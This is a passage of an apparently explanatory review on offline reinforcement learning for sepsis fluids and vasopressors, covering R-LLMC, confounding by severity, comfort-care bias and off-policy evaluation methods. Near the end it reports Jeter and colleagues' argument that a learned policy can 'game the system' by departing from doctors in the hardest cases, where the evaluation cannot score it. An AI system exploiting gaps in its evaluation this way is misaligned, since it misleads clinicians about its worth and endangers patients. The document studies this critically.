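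Suppose the language model matches the clinicians' probabilities for the woman's three options, with 0.60 for the bolus, 0.35 for norepinephrine and 0.05 for both, and the critic ranks both first, then norepinephrine, then the bolus. The program then recommends both with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent, and norepinephrine alone 65 percent of the time. Drawing from clinician-like proposals limits the critic's influence, since no treatment can become more than eight times as likely as the language model made it. But a treatment that 5 percent of clinicians chose can still make up a third of the recommendations. If the gap test discards the combination, the program recommends norepinephrine alone 97 percent of the time. The recommendations therefore depend heavily on the gap test, which Pei and colleagues describe as a heuristic and not a measure of safety.

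On the 500 test patients, R-LLMC had an estimated value of 0.881, compared with 0.667 for clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95 percent interval 0.091 to 0.300). Pei and colleagues gave +100 for survival to discharge and −100 for death, then divided by 100, so each patient contributes +1 or −1 before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and an average of 9.6 steps, the average value would have been about 0.92 if every patient had survived.

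On that scale, 0.881 would correspond to a death rate of about 2 percent, in a group where 15.2 percent of patients died. The gain of 0.214 would mean roughly 12 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Pei and colleagues warn against reading the values as changes in mortality, and an effect this large is hard to believe when large trials of fluid strategies found almost no difference. The interval around 0.881 also extends to 0.968, which is higher than the value would be if every patient survived. Without the gap test, the estimate was 1.022, which is impossible on this scale.

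The estimate is unstable because R-LLMC's recommendations differ so much from the recorded care. After reweighting, the effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which doesn't reweight patients, gave a smaller gain of 0.118.

Nearly all the estimated gain seems to come from the critic's choice among the proposals, not from the language model. When Pei and colleagues replaced the language model with a small numerical network trained to imitate clinicians, the main estimate was practically the same, at 0.880, and the FQE estimate was slightly higher. Without the critic, both kinds of proposal had an FQE value of 0.583, close to the clinicians' 0.567. The critic alone, with no proposals to limit it, had about the same FQE value as R-LLMC, but its choices differed much more from recorded practice.

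Pei and colleagues also tested R-LLMC on 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital, 34 percent of whom died. They kept the language model unchanged, trained a new critic on local data and considered only vasopressor doses. The estimated gain over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so there may be no gain.

After the program chooses a dose, another language model writes the explanation. This model is given the dose and up to four recent sets of measurements, but not the critic's values. Its explanation therefore can't change the recommendation or tell the doctor why the critic rated that dose above the alternatives. Pei and colleagues trained it on explanations written by another model that had been given the outcome of each patient's stay. They removed explicit mentions of the outcome but acknowledge that some hindsight may remain.

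In an example from Pei and colleagues, the program recommends continuing a high volume of fluid for a patient who has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a lot of fluid. An imagined reviewer sees these measurements beside the recommendation and lowers the fluid from level 4 to level 1. They did not test whether real doctors would notice the problem, or whether the explanation would convince them that the recommendation was sound.

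## When the treatment is a sign of how ill the patient was

Algorithms that learn from outcomes compare patients who got one treatment with similar patients who got another. But doctors give the strongest treatments to the patients who worry them most, and those patients die more often regardless of treatment. If the record doesn't show how ill they were, the algorithm attributes their extra deaths to the treatment, an error called confounding by severity. Dividing the record into time windows can cause this error, because averaging the readings in a window can hide the one that prompted the treatment. The error also occurs when every time in the record is exact.

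### How a helpful drug comes to look harmful

Suppose 100 patients have severe sepsis and 100 have mild sepsis, and doctors give a vasopressor to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones.

| Patients | Deaths with the vasopressor | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6.4 of 80 (8%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 16.4 of 100 (16.4%) |

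The drug lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases, yet the treated patients die twice as often as the untreated ones, because four-fifths of the treated patients were severely ill. If all 200 patients had received the drug, 22.5 percent would have died, compared with 29 percent if nobody had. An algorithm that can't distinguish severe cases from mild ones will learn to withhold the drug. More data wouldn't help, because records of two million such patients would give the same percentages.

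A rough measure of severity helps less than one might expect. Suppose the record contains a score that labels 80 percent of each group correctly. Among patients labelled severe, 38 percent of the treated and 29 percent of the untreated die. Among those labelled mild, about 22 and 10 percent do, so the drug looks harmful under both labels. If the score is right 95 percent of the time, the drug looks helpful for patients labelled severe but still harmful for those labelled mild, of whom 11 percent of the treated and 9 percent of the untreated die. This is because a few severely ill patients are mislabelled as mild, and doctors treat most of them.

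### Information missing from the record

To learn from past records, researchers usually assume that there is *no unmeasured confounding*. In symbols, for every treatment a,

A ⊥ Y(a) | H

Here H is the recorded history up to the decision, A is the treatment the doctor chose, and Y(a) is how the patient would have fared on treatment a. The symbol ⊥ means that, among patients with the same history, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how they would have fared. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that researchers often make this assumption without stating it, and that it is almost always false when nobody knows exactly how the decisions were made.

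A doctor may see that a patient is grey and confused, hear that the abscess causing her infection can't be drained until morning, and learn from her family that she wouldn't want a ventilator. The 40 or so measurements that a typical sepsis program uses include little of this. Namkoong and colleagues add that emergency patients often have no earlier records at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the first antibiotics, and also makes the patient more likely to die.

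A possible example is the patient with persistently low blood pressure for whom Jeter and colleagues' program recommended no treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the patient's doctors had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours, with little or no increase in vasopressors. They thought factors outside the data probably explained this. A decision to limit treatment could be one such factor, but the measurements can't confirm it.

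Some studies defend the assumption on weak grounds. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) justifies it for MIMIC-III by saying that the study used the AI Clinician's data preparation and all the available measurements thought to be relevant, but neither can make up for information that nobody recorded.

Even a weak hidden influence can become a large error over many decisions. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, reversed here to fit sepsis, half the patients will die and half will survive, whatever treatment they get. Doctors have a faint sense of which are which, and at each decision they give a drug to 59 percent of the patients who will die and 41 percent of those who will survive. After 18 decisions, 512 of every 513 patients who got the drug every time die, and 512 of every 513 who never got it survive. The drug does nothing,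 but an evaluation based on these records would make it appear to kill almost everyone.

### Clusters that mix shock with milder illness

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* traced this bias to the way a program groups its patients. The study first applied ordinary clustering to patients' measurements from 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. In the 15 clusters with the most septic shock, patients in shock had received a much higher median vasopressor dose than others in the same cluster. Doctors were therefore distinguishing between patients whom the program treated as identical. The less ill patients got less treatment and survived more often, so a program that must choose one dose for the whole cluster will tend to pick one that is too low for those in shock.

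The study's remedy was *canonical correlation analysis*. This finds weighted sums of the measurements and recent treatments that correlate as closely as possible with the clinician's next treatment, the diagnosis (sepsis, septic shock or neither) and whether the patient died. Clustering on the five best sums gives more weight to measurements that matter for treatment and survival. Patients in shock then shared clusters with other patients less often, and when they did share a cluster, the two groups' median doses were much closer.

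This shows that the clusters improved, but the study did not compare the recommended doses before and after the change. Some of the bias seems to have remained. Even with the new clusters, a policy of giving every patient no vasopressor and at most 100 mL of fluid per four-hour window had about the same estimated value as the clinicians' care, which is hard to believe for patients in septic shock. The method can also reweight only what is in the record, and when doctors treat everyone in a cluster alike, there are fewer patients to compare.

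In their critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this estimate uses only patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. They argued that their own policy did not have this problem because it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave, whereas a policy biased towards healthy patients would mostly recommend no treatment. This is a reasonable defence of the vasopressor advice, but the policy also recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, as would be expected from confounding by severity. Vasopressor estimates are also subject to an opposite bias, in favour of treatment, because doctors often stop vasopressors when a patient is about to die.

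### When treatment becomes comfort care

Suppose the woman with septic shock gets worse. On the third day her lactate is 9 mmol/L, several organs are failing, and her family and doctors agree to stop treatments that only prolong her dying. A nurse turns off the norepinephrine at 15:00, and she dies at 17:00. The numerical record shows a very high lactate, a norepinephrine dose that drops to zero, and a death.

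An algorithm that learns from outcomes may therefore recommend continuing norepinephrine in patients who can't recover. One that imitates clinicians instead learns that a very high lactate calls for less norepinephrine, so it may recommend a lower dose for a patient who could still be saved.

Decisions to withhold or withdraw life support are too common to ignore. Perche, Goutay and colleagues, in *Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2019), studied 444 patients admitted to one French unit with infections. Doctors made such a decision for 28 percent of them, and 31 percent of all the patients died. *Causes and characteristics of death in patients with acute hypoxemic respiratory failure* covers 385 patients and lists sepsis among the most common causes of death. Doctors had withdrawn life support from the vast majority of those who died.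 Practice also differs greatly between hospitals. Ren and Liao, whose study follows, cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths preceded by withdrawal ranged from 0 to 84 percent.

### Auditing two models with altered patients

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested whether models learn to reduce treatment when they should increase it, a failure they call *toxic mimicry*. They trained two models on MIMIC-III, using the AI Clinician's data preparation, 44 measurements, exact doses of fluid and vasopressor, and a history of six four-hour steps.

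The Medical Decision Transformer (MedDT) is an ordinary Decision Transformer, so its inputs include the patient's earlier doses. The Historical Causal Transformer (HCT-RL) doesn't receive the earlier doses, so it can't copy them. It estimates how likely clinicians were to give each recorded dose and gives the more likely doses less weight when it learns values. It uses conservative Q-learning and is also trained to imitate clinicians and predict the next measurements.

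MedDT scored better on the standard measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) also gave it a slightly higher value, 65.3 against 63.4. The lower error is unsurprising, because infusions often continue unchanged and only MedDT received the previous dose as an input. Ren and Liao then ran three audits, altering test patients' measurements to see how the recommended doses changed.

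Ren and Liao added random noise to creatinine, reasoning that a small change in it shouldn't affect the doses. Over five training runs, the recommendations moved by an average of 0.060 for MedDT and 0.032 for HCT-RL. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, the figures were 0.062 and 0.003. Ren and Liao describe MedDT's sensitivity as rising on the new data, but that was true only of the single run in their figure, and the average barely changed. A model that recommended the same dose for everyone would get a perfect score on this test. Creatinine is also an odd choice, since it measures kidney function and doctors may reasonably give less fluid when the kidneys fail.

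To test how each model responded to rising lactate, the researchers set lactate to the same value at all six steps and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this for 15 values, from two standard deviations below the average to five above. HCT-RL's treatment rose steadily with lactate, by about 10 percent in all. MedDT's fell by about 15 percent at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at the highest values. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT.

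The difference in direction is striking, but the correlation doesn't measure the size of the change. It would be +1.00 if treatment rose at every step, even if the total rise was 1 percent. The audit also combines fluid and vasopressor in one number, so it can't show which of the two fell, though Ren and Liao's abstract reports that MedDT reduced vasopressors. The result comes from one training run of each model, and Ren and Liao didn't repeat this audit on MIMIC-IV.

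Another audit lowered mean arterial pressure in ten steps, first on its own and then together with a rising heart rate and lactate. A good policy should raise the vasopressor dose faster in the second case, because the patient is deteriorating in several ways, and HCT-RL did so. MedDT responded almost identically in both cases on MIMIC-III, and on MIMIC-IV it gave less vasopressor when the other signs also worsened. This is the most realistic audit because the three measurements often change together in shock, but it too relies on one run of each model.

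Changing lactate alone may create unrealistic patients. A person whose lactate has been extremely high for 24 hours will rarely have normal acidity and blood pressure, so the models are extrapolating. The lowest lactate values may even be negative, which is impossible. If the average were 2.5 mmol/L and the standard deviation 2, two standard deviations below the average would be −1.5. The altered record is even less realistic for MedDT, because it combines the new lactate with doses that doctors chose for the old one. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their tests assume each measurement can change independently.

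The audits are also only as good as the guideline. Ren and Liao rely on its advice to use lactate to guide resuscitation, but lactate can stay high because a failing liver clears it slowly, in which case more fluid may do harm. Most of the guideline's statements on fluids and vasopressors are conditional, and the purpose of this research is to improve on current practice. The audit would fail a policy that was right to depart from the guideline, and would pass one that raised already dangerous doses slightly as lactate rose. Ren and Liao accept that passing is not evidence of better outcomes.

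Ren and Liao's explanation for MedDT's behaviour is plausible but untested. They write that the records have no labels to separate comfort care from other dose reductions. But according to reprodicu's *CODE STATUS*, a guide to where intensive-care databases store decisions about resuscitation, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both have timed entries for these decisions, and one possible value is "Comfort measures only". Ren and Liao could have removed the data recorded after such entries, retrained MedDT and checked whether its treatment still fell as lactate rose.

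HCT-RL may also have passed for reasons unrelated to comfort care. During imitation, its training gave 21 times as much weight to steps at which clinicians gave a drug, which pushes it towards treating. Its other weighting reduces the influence of common choices, so stopping treatment may gain influence if it is a rare choice at a given set of measurements. Leaving out past doses has a drawback, since it led Lu and colleagues' networks to recommend much higher doses.

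### More measurements and comfort-care labels

The most direct remedy for hidden confounding is to record and use more of what doctors know. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) trained policies for fluids and vasopressors on a database of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and hid 14 variables, including age, weight and several diagnoses. The score of the conservative Q-learning policy fell from 68.2 to 59.3, in an evaluation that could still use the hidden variables. This suggests that adding such variables is worthwhile, provided they were known before the decision. But researchers can't measure the effect of variables that nobody recorded.

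Timed comfort-care entries are a better sign that treatment was withdrawn than the AI Clinician's rule, under which withdrawal was presumed if a vasopressor was stopped and the patient died within 24 hours. Researchers could end a patient's treatment data at the comfort-care entry but still count the death. Dropping these patients altogether would remove many of the sickest people from the data because of something that happened later.

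Labels need to distinguish do-not-resuscitate orders from comfort care. A do-not-resuscitate order usually rules out restarting the heart but may leave all other treatment in place. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* followed 10,157 patients at one American hospital who were receiving life-sustaining treatment with no limits on resuscitation. Later, 1,669 got do-not-resuscitate orders and 770 moved to comfort care. Treating every such order as comfort care would therefore discard a lot of active treatment from the data. Labels also arrive late, because a doctor may stop raising doses hours before anyone records a formal decision. This may be common, since *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income* lists both withholding and withdrawing treatment among the main ways patients die in intensive care worldwide.

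### Bounds on hidden confounding

Researchers can also accept that a factor is missing and calculate how much it would have to matter to change the conclusion, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. One common version assumes that knowing the hidden factor would multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most a number, Λ. In the invented example, doctors treated half of all patients, so the overall odds were 1 to 1. The odds were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so the true Λ was 4.

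Each patient in the example then stands for between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ patients. Giving those who died the smallest and then the largest weights allowed, while keeping the total at 200, produces these ranges:

| Λ | Deaths if everyone got the drug | Deaths if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 33% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 24.8 to 49.5% | 12.3 to 24.6% |
| 4 | 20.6 to 58.1% | 10.3 to 41.0% |

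At 2, the drug still looks harmful, by a very small margin. At 4, the ranges overlap and include the true rates of 22.5 and 29 percent, so the analysis correctly shows that these data aren't enough to tell whether the drug helps.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, applied this kind of bound to sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III, with a reward of +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. Assuming no hidden confounders, the learned policy had a strongly positive value for most patients. With Λ at 2, its average worst-case value was slightly negative, so it could do more harm than good. They also trained a policy to maximize its worst-case value. Its average value was still positive at 2 but mostly negative at 3. As Λ rose from 1 to 2.5, this policy left many more patients untreated and gave both fluids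 and vasopressors to more than ten times as many patients.

These bounds are partly too pessimistic, since many of the values at 3 were below −1, the value of certain death. They may also be too optimistic in another way, because the method assumes that the hidden factor does not carry over from one decision to the next, whereas a family's wish to limit treatment usually lasts.

No one can find the right Λ from the records, but the influence of recorded variables gives some idea of its size. Pace and colleagues measured the largest ratio by which each variable changed the probability of a treatment. The ratio was 48 for age, 3.2 for surgical status and 2.8 for a diagnosis of sepsis. These are maximum ratios of probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with Λ, but they make a hidden factor of 2 seem quite possible.

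The bounds are narrower if only one decision is confounded. Namkoong and colleagues tested this on simulated sepsis patients, with hidden factors affecting only the first decision about antibiotics. Their method could show that giving antibiotics was better even when it allowed for slightly more confounding than the simulation contained. A simpler bound could no longer show this at much lower levels of confounding. However, doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors throughout a stay, and hidden information can affect every adjustment.

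Pace and colleagues account for uncertainty about the hidden factor during learning. They train several models that explain the same records under different assumptions about that factor, and lower a treatment's value where the models' estimates of it differ. More data would remove the uncertainty that comes from having few patients, but not these differences. With all 14 variables hidden, their policy scored 62.2, against 59.3 for ordinary conservative Q-learning. With none hidden, it scored slightly lower, 67.6 against 68.2. But the models cover only some of the possible explanations, and the true one may not be among them.

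### Natural experiments and trials

An *instrumental variable* affects which treatment patients get but has no other connection with their outcomes. Suppose one doctor gives vasopressors to 60 percent of patients and another to 40 percent, and which doctor a patient sees depends only on the rota. Any difference in deaths between the two doctors' patients then comes from the drug, even if nobody recorded how ill the patients were.

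A doctor who starts vasopressors early may also give antibiotics sooner, which breaks the second condition. The method also needs a lot of data. If the drug lowers the death rate by 6.5 percentage points, as in the invented example, the two doctors' death rates would differ by only 1.3 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 18,000 patients per doctor, about as many as most sepsis studies get from all of MIMIC-III. A policy that chooses among 25 treatments every four hours would need far more patients, along with instruments that affect each of those choices. Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend bounds for cases where no instrument is available.

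Researchers can check the method against randomised trials. They select recorded patients who would have qualified for a trial, use their model to estimate how the trial's two strategies would differ in effect, and compare the estimate with the trial's result. CLASSIC, for example, found almost no difference in deaths between restricted and standard fluid. If a model trained on hospital records predicted that the same restriction would save ten lives per hundred patients, confounding would be a likely explanation. A small mismatch is weak evidence of confounding, because the trial's patients may differ from those in the records. A match is also limited evidence that the model is reliable. The model could overestimate the benefit for some patients and the harm for others and still get the average right, but a personalised policy depends on those differences between patients.

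## Estimating a policy's worth from past records

Even if the records held everything that influenced the doctors' choices, researchers would still have to work out how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from records of care given under a different policy. Some methods give more weight to past patients whose care happened to match the new policy. Others model what follows each treatment and use the model to calculate the policy's value. Both kinds of method can produce a precise number even when the records contain almost no relevant patients.

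### Importance sampling

Clinicians gave a bolus to 120 of the 200 invented patients who resembled the woman with septic shock, and 84 of those 120 survived. They raised norepinephrine in another 70, of whom 52 survived, and gave both treatments to the remaining ten. A new policy would raise norepinephrine in 70 percent of such patients and give a bolus to the other 30 percent. Clinicians raised norepinephrine alone in 35 percent, half as often as the policy would, so each of those patients counts twice. They gave a bolus alone to 60 percent, twice as often as the policy would, so each of those patients counts half. The policy would never give both treatments, so the ten patients who got both have a weight of zero. The policy's estimated survival rate is (2 × 52 + 0.5 × 84) / 200, or 73 percent.

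The calculation multiplies and divides by the same number. If π_e is the policy under evaluation, π_b the behaviour policy and R(a) the average reward after treatment a, then

Σ π_e(a) × R(a) = Σ π_b(a) × [π_e(a) / π_b(a)] × R(a)

The left side is the value researchers want to estimate. The right side is an average over the treatments clinicians actually chose, which are in the records, with each patient's outcome multiplied by the ratio in brackets.

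The same trick works for a whole stay. The probability of a particular stay is the product of the probabilities of each treatment and of each change in the patient's condition. Those changes have the same probability whoever chose the treatment, so they cancel, and only the treatment ratios remain:

w = [π_e(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_e(a₂ | s₂) / π_b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The *importance sampling* estimate for N patients, where G is a patient's total discounted reward, is

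V = (1/N) × Σ w × G

The estimate of a policy's worth is right on average if the state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy would choose, and the estimate of clinicians' treatment habits is accurate.

An estimator that is right on average isn't much use if its individual estimates vary widely. Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment, and clinicians choose that treatment half the time at each of 12 four-hour steps. Every match doubles a patient's weight, so a patient who matches at all 12 steps has a weight of 2¹², or 4,096, and everyone else has a weight of zero. If the reward for survival is 100, the policy's true value can't exceed 100, but with 4,000 patients the estimate is 0 if nobody matches, about 102 if one survivor does and about 205 if two do.

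*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ (w × G) / Σ w

Now the estimate is 100 whether one survivor matches or two, and it always stays within the range of outcomes in the data. But WIS is biased when few patients match. With a single match, the estimate is just that patient's outcome. The bias disappears only as the number of matches grows.

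Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested both kinds of estimator on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They learned a policy over 750 clusters and repeated the evaluation on 50 random splits of the data. The reward was +100 or −100, but the unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. The weighted estimates looked reasonable, but Gottesman and colleagues consider the unweighted estimates' failure a warning about both, because both depend on the same few patients.

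### How quickly the matching patients run out

In the 12-step example, one stay in 4,096 matches the policy to the end. If clinicians instead agreed with the policy 80 percent of the time at each step, about one in 15 would. The number of matching stays therefore depends far more on the rate of agreement than on the size of the database. A test set of 3,855 patients would contain about 265 matching stays at 80 percent agreement, but probably one or none at 50 percent.

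On average, only 25 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test set had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 in the data as a whole, because clinicians have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. The estimate therefore provides almost no information about patients who need days of treatment. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always picks the clinicians' most common treatment in each state, which is as close to their practice as a policy with one fixed choice per state can get. Even so, only 167 patients matched that policy, with stays of six steps.

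Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician by showing that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5 percent of the time. In the other 237, they had given it 5 percent of the time or less. These figures offer some reassurance that the advice is not bizarre, but much less that the evaluation is reliable. If each recommended treatment had a 5 percent chance of being given, a patient's care would match the advice for three steps in a row only once in 8,000 times.

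The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how concentrated the weights are:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose four patients have weights of 8, 1, 1 and 0. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 66, so the ESS is 100 / 66, or about 1.5 patients. The first patient has 80 percent of the total weight. If that patient survived and the next two died, WIS gives a value of +60 on the ±100 scale. If those outcomes were reversed, it gives −60. Gottesman and colleagues use "effective sample size" for the number of patients with nonzero weight, three here, so figures from different papers don't always measure the same thing.

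Sun and Tang raise the ESS in two ways. They soften the policy so that it follows its own recommendation 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks treatments with the same probabilities as the clinicians. A recorded treatment that differs from the recommendation then multiplies the patient's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. They also cap each patient's weight at 1.438 raised to the number of steps, which is about 78 for 12 steps. The table shows the effect of both methods on 4,096 patients whose doctors agree with the policy half the time.

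| Weights | Approximate ESS |
|---|---|
| Strict policy | 1 |
| Softened policy | 3 |
| Softened policy with capped weights | 27 |

Softening alone hardly helps. The cap helps more, but it works by giving patients who matched at 11 steps the same weight as those who matched at all 12. The result is the value of a mixture of the policy and ordinary care, and the higher ESS doesn't measure how much of that mixture is ordinary care. Gottesman and colleagues prefer to learn a policy that spreads its probability over several treatments from the start, which also leaves the doctor a choice.

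A newer approach, *marginalised* importance weighting, avoids the long product by comparing how often patients would be in a given state and get a given treatment under the policy with how often this happens in the records. The weights are estimated with a model, which can be wrong. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects them after fitting. In tests on tasks that don't resemble intensive-care records, the correction reduced the average error in a policy's value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a set of standard benchmark tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task.

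### Getting the clinicians' habits right

Researchers have to estimate the probability that a doctor would have given each treatment, and errors in these estimates also multiply across steps. A model of clinicians' habits is *calibrated* if, among the cases where it gives a treatment an 80 percent chance, clinicians chose that treatment 80 percent of the time. Suppose the true probability is 80 percent at each of 12 steps, but an overconfident network estimates 90 percent. A patient whose treatment matches the policy at every step should have a weight of 14.6 but gets 3.5. If the network makes this mistake only for mildly ill patients, severely ill patients count four times too much relative to them, and dividing by the total weight doesn't correct this.

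Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found this danger in real medical data, where neural networks gave very poorly calibrated estimates of clinicians' habits. A simple nearest-neighbour model, which looks up what clinicians did in the most similar recorded states, was better calibrated and led to better estimates of a policy's value. Sun and Tang followed this approach and report only evaluations that use the nearest-neighbour model, because the neural network's effective sample size (ESS) was low.

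Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating clinicians' treatment probabilities from the same data used for the evaluation often gives a smaller error than estimating them from separate patients or using the true probabilities. Suppose clinicians give norepinephrine to half of all patients in some state, but by chance 60 of the 100 in the test set received it. For a policy of always giving it, the true probability gives each of the 60 a weight of 2, so together they count as 120 patients. The observed share of 60 percent gives each a weight of 1.67, so together they count as 100, the actual number.

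### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) doesn't need patients who match throughout. It starts with arbitrary Q-values and, for every recorded step, computes a target:

r + γ × Σ π_e(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

It then fits new Q-values to these targets and repeats the process until the Q-values settle. The policy's value is the average Q-value of the treatments it would give in patients' first states. The targets resemble those in deep Q-learning, but they use the average Q-value of the treatments the policy would choose next instead of the highest Q-value. If the next state has values of 0.40 for a bolus and 0.49 for more norepinephrine, and the policy chooses them 30 and 70 percent of the time, the average is 0.463.

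FQE can use even a single step in which a patient's treatment matched the policy, so it uses far more of the data than importance sampling and its estimates vary less. To be accurate, it needs a state that contains whatever matters for the future, a network that can represent the true values, and records that cover the treatments the policy chooses. Where the records don't cover those treatments, the network extrapolates, and the error spreads to earlier decisions as it does in Q-learning. A tiny ESS can reveal problems with importance sampling, but FQE has no equivalent warning sign. Errors from data preparation can also affect its estimates. In the diabetes trial, FQE overestimated policies trained on binned data.

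FQE is still much safer than estimating a policy's value directly from the inflated Q-values that produced it. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) compared the two methods on policies for preventing blood clots, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Across about 450 runs, the direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates.

Models of how patients move between states can overestimate a policy's worth just as much. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, 21 percent of patients died and the average stay was 13 steps. With their discount of 0.95 per step, the clinicians' care should be worth about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived would be worth about 51. Using their model, they estimated that its best policy was worth about 70. A policy could reach that value only if every patient survived and left after about seven steps.

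After critics of the AI Clinician asked for evidence that its model of patients fitted the data, Komorowski and colleagues used the model to simulate 2.5 million patients treated as clinicians had treated the real ones. Simulated mortality was 22.47 percent, and actual mortality was 22.5 percent. But a model made by counting recorded transitions should reproduce the average outcome of the care in those records. The simulation did not test the model's predictions for different care, and the evaluation of the AI Clinician's policy depends on those predictions.

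### Doubly robust estimation

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Working backwards from the end of a stay, it computes for each step

V(t) = V̂(s) + ρ × [r + γ × V(t+1) − Q̂(s, a)]

Here Q̂ is the model's value for the recorded treatment, V̂ is its value for the state under the policy, and ρ is the treatment ratio π_e / π_b for that step. The term in brackets is the model's error on what happened.

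The effect of the correction is easy to see with a single decision. Suppose the policy always raises norepinephrine, and the model predicts that 80 percent of the 200 patients would survive. Of the 70 who got that treatment, the model predicted 56 survivors and there were 52. The treatment probability is 0.35, so each of the 70 has a weight of 1/0.35 and the correction is (52 − 56) / 0.35 / 200, or −5.7 percentage points. This lowers the estimate to 74.3 percent, the survival rate of the 70. Suppose instead that the model correctly predicts 74.3 percent but the treatment probability is wrongly set at 0.50. The model's errors add up to zero, so the wrong weight has no effect and the estimate stays at 74.3 percent. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 80 percent and a probability of 0.50, the estimate is 76 percent.

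Doubly robust estimation is less reliable in sepsis than its name suggests. Its correction to the model's prediction again multiplies ratios over 12 steps, so it may depend on a handful of patients. If no patient's treatment matches the policy, only the model's prediction remains. In Gottesman and colleagues' comparison, a weighted doubly robust estimator made the learned policy look better than clinicians' care, with a fairly tight spread. Estimates that used weights without the model varied much more and showed no advantage. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the favourable result partly to the model's overly optimistic predictions. Pei and colleagues' estimated gain for R-LLMC also comes from a doubly robust estimator, with an effective sample of about two patients. Combining weights with a model doesn't help when doctors acted on something missing from the record, because both are then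 wrong.

### The policy of never treating anyone

Gottesman and colleagues ran the same evaluation on two policies that nobody would defend, one that picked doses at random and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. Under the model-free estimator, never treating scored higher than both the learned policy and the clinicians, because only the least ill patients have records that match that policy.

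Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both this critique and the AI Clinician paper, which appeared some months later. Jeter and colleagues then pointed out the same problem in the AI Clinician's results.

Their own version of the program used only patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, 40 percent of whom died. The clinicians' care was worth 15 to 20 on the ±100 scale, which is consistent with that death rate. The best learned policy was worth 40, which corresponds to a death rate of about 30 percent. Yet this program advised no treatment during hours of low blood pressure, so a policy can appear to save one patient in ten and still give advice that would alarm a doctor.

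Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation does not score a policy where it departs from the doctors' decisions, so the policy can "game the system" by acting differently in the hardest cases. Komorowski and colleagues replied that little can be inferred where two policies differ, whichever is right, and that there was no evidence that the evaluation favoured less sick patients. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much narrower group of patients, which left out the decision whether to start treatment.

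The mechanism Jeter and colleagues describe is real when data are scarce, though the objection about the different model is fair. In a sample of 100 mildly and 100 severely ill patients, a policy might agree with the doctors about the mild cases but recommend a treatment for the severe ones that 1 percent of doctors would choose. On average, one severely ill patient matches the policy and is weighted a hundredfold, which keeps the estimate roughly accurate. But 37 percent of the time none does, and the WIS estimate for all patients is then just the survival rate of the mildly ill. Researchers can look for this problem by comparing the matching patients with the rest. Gottesman and colleagues did so using lengths of stay, and their learned policy failed the check.

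### Mortality and the distance from the recommended dose

Komorowski and colleagues' plot of mortality against distance from the recommended dose did the most to make the AI Clinician persuasive, and it can be drawn without an estimator. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a policy they had learned from similar data, for random doses, and for no treatment. All three gave the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

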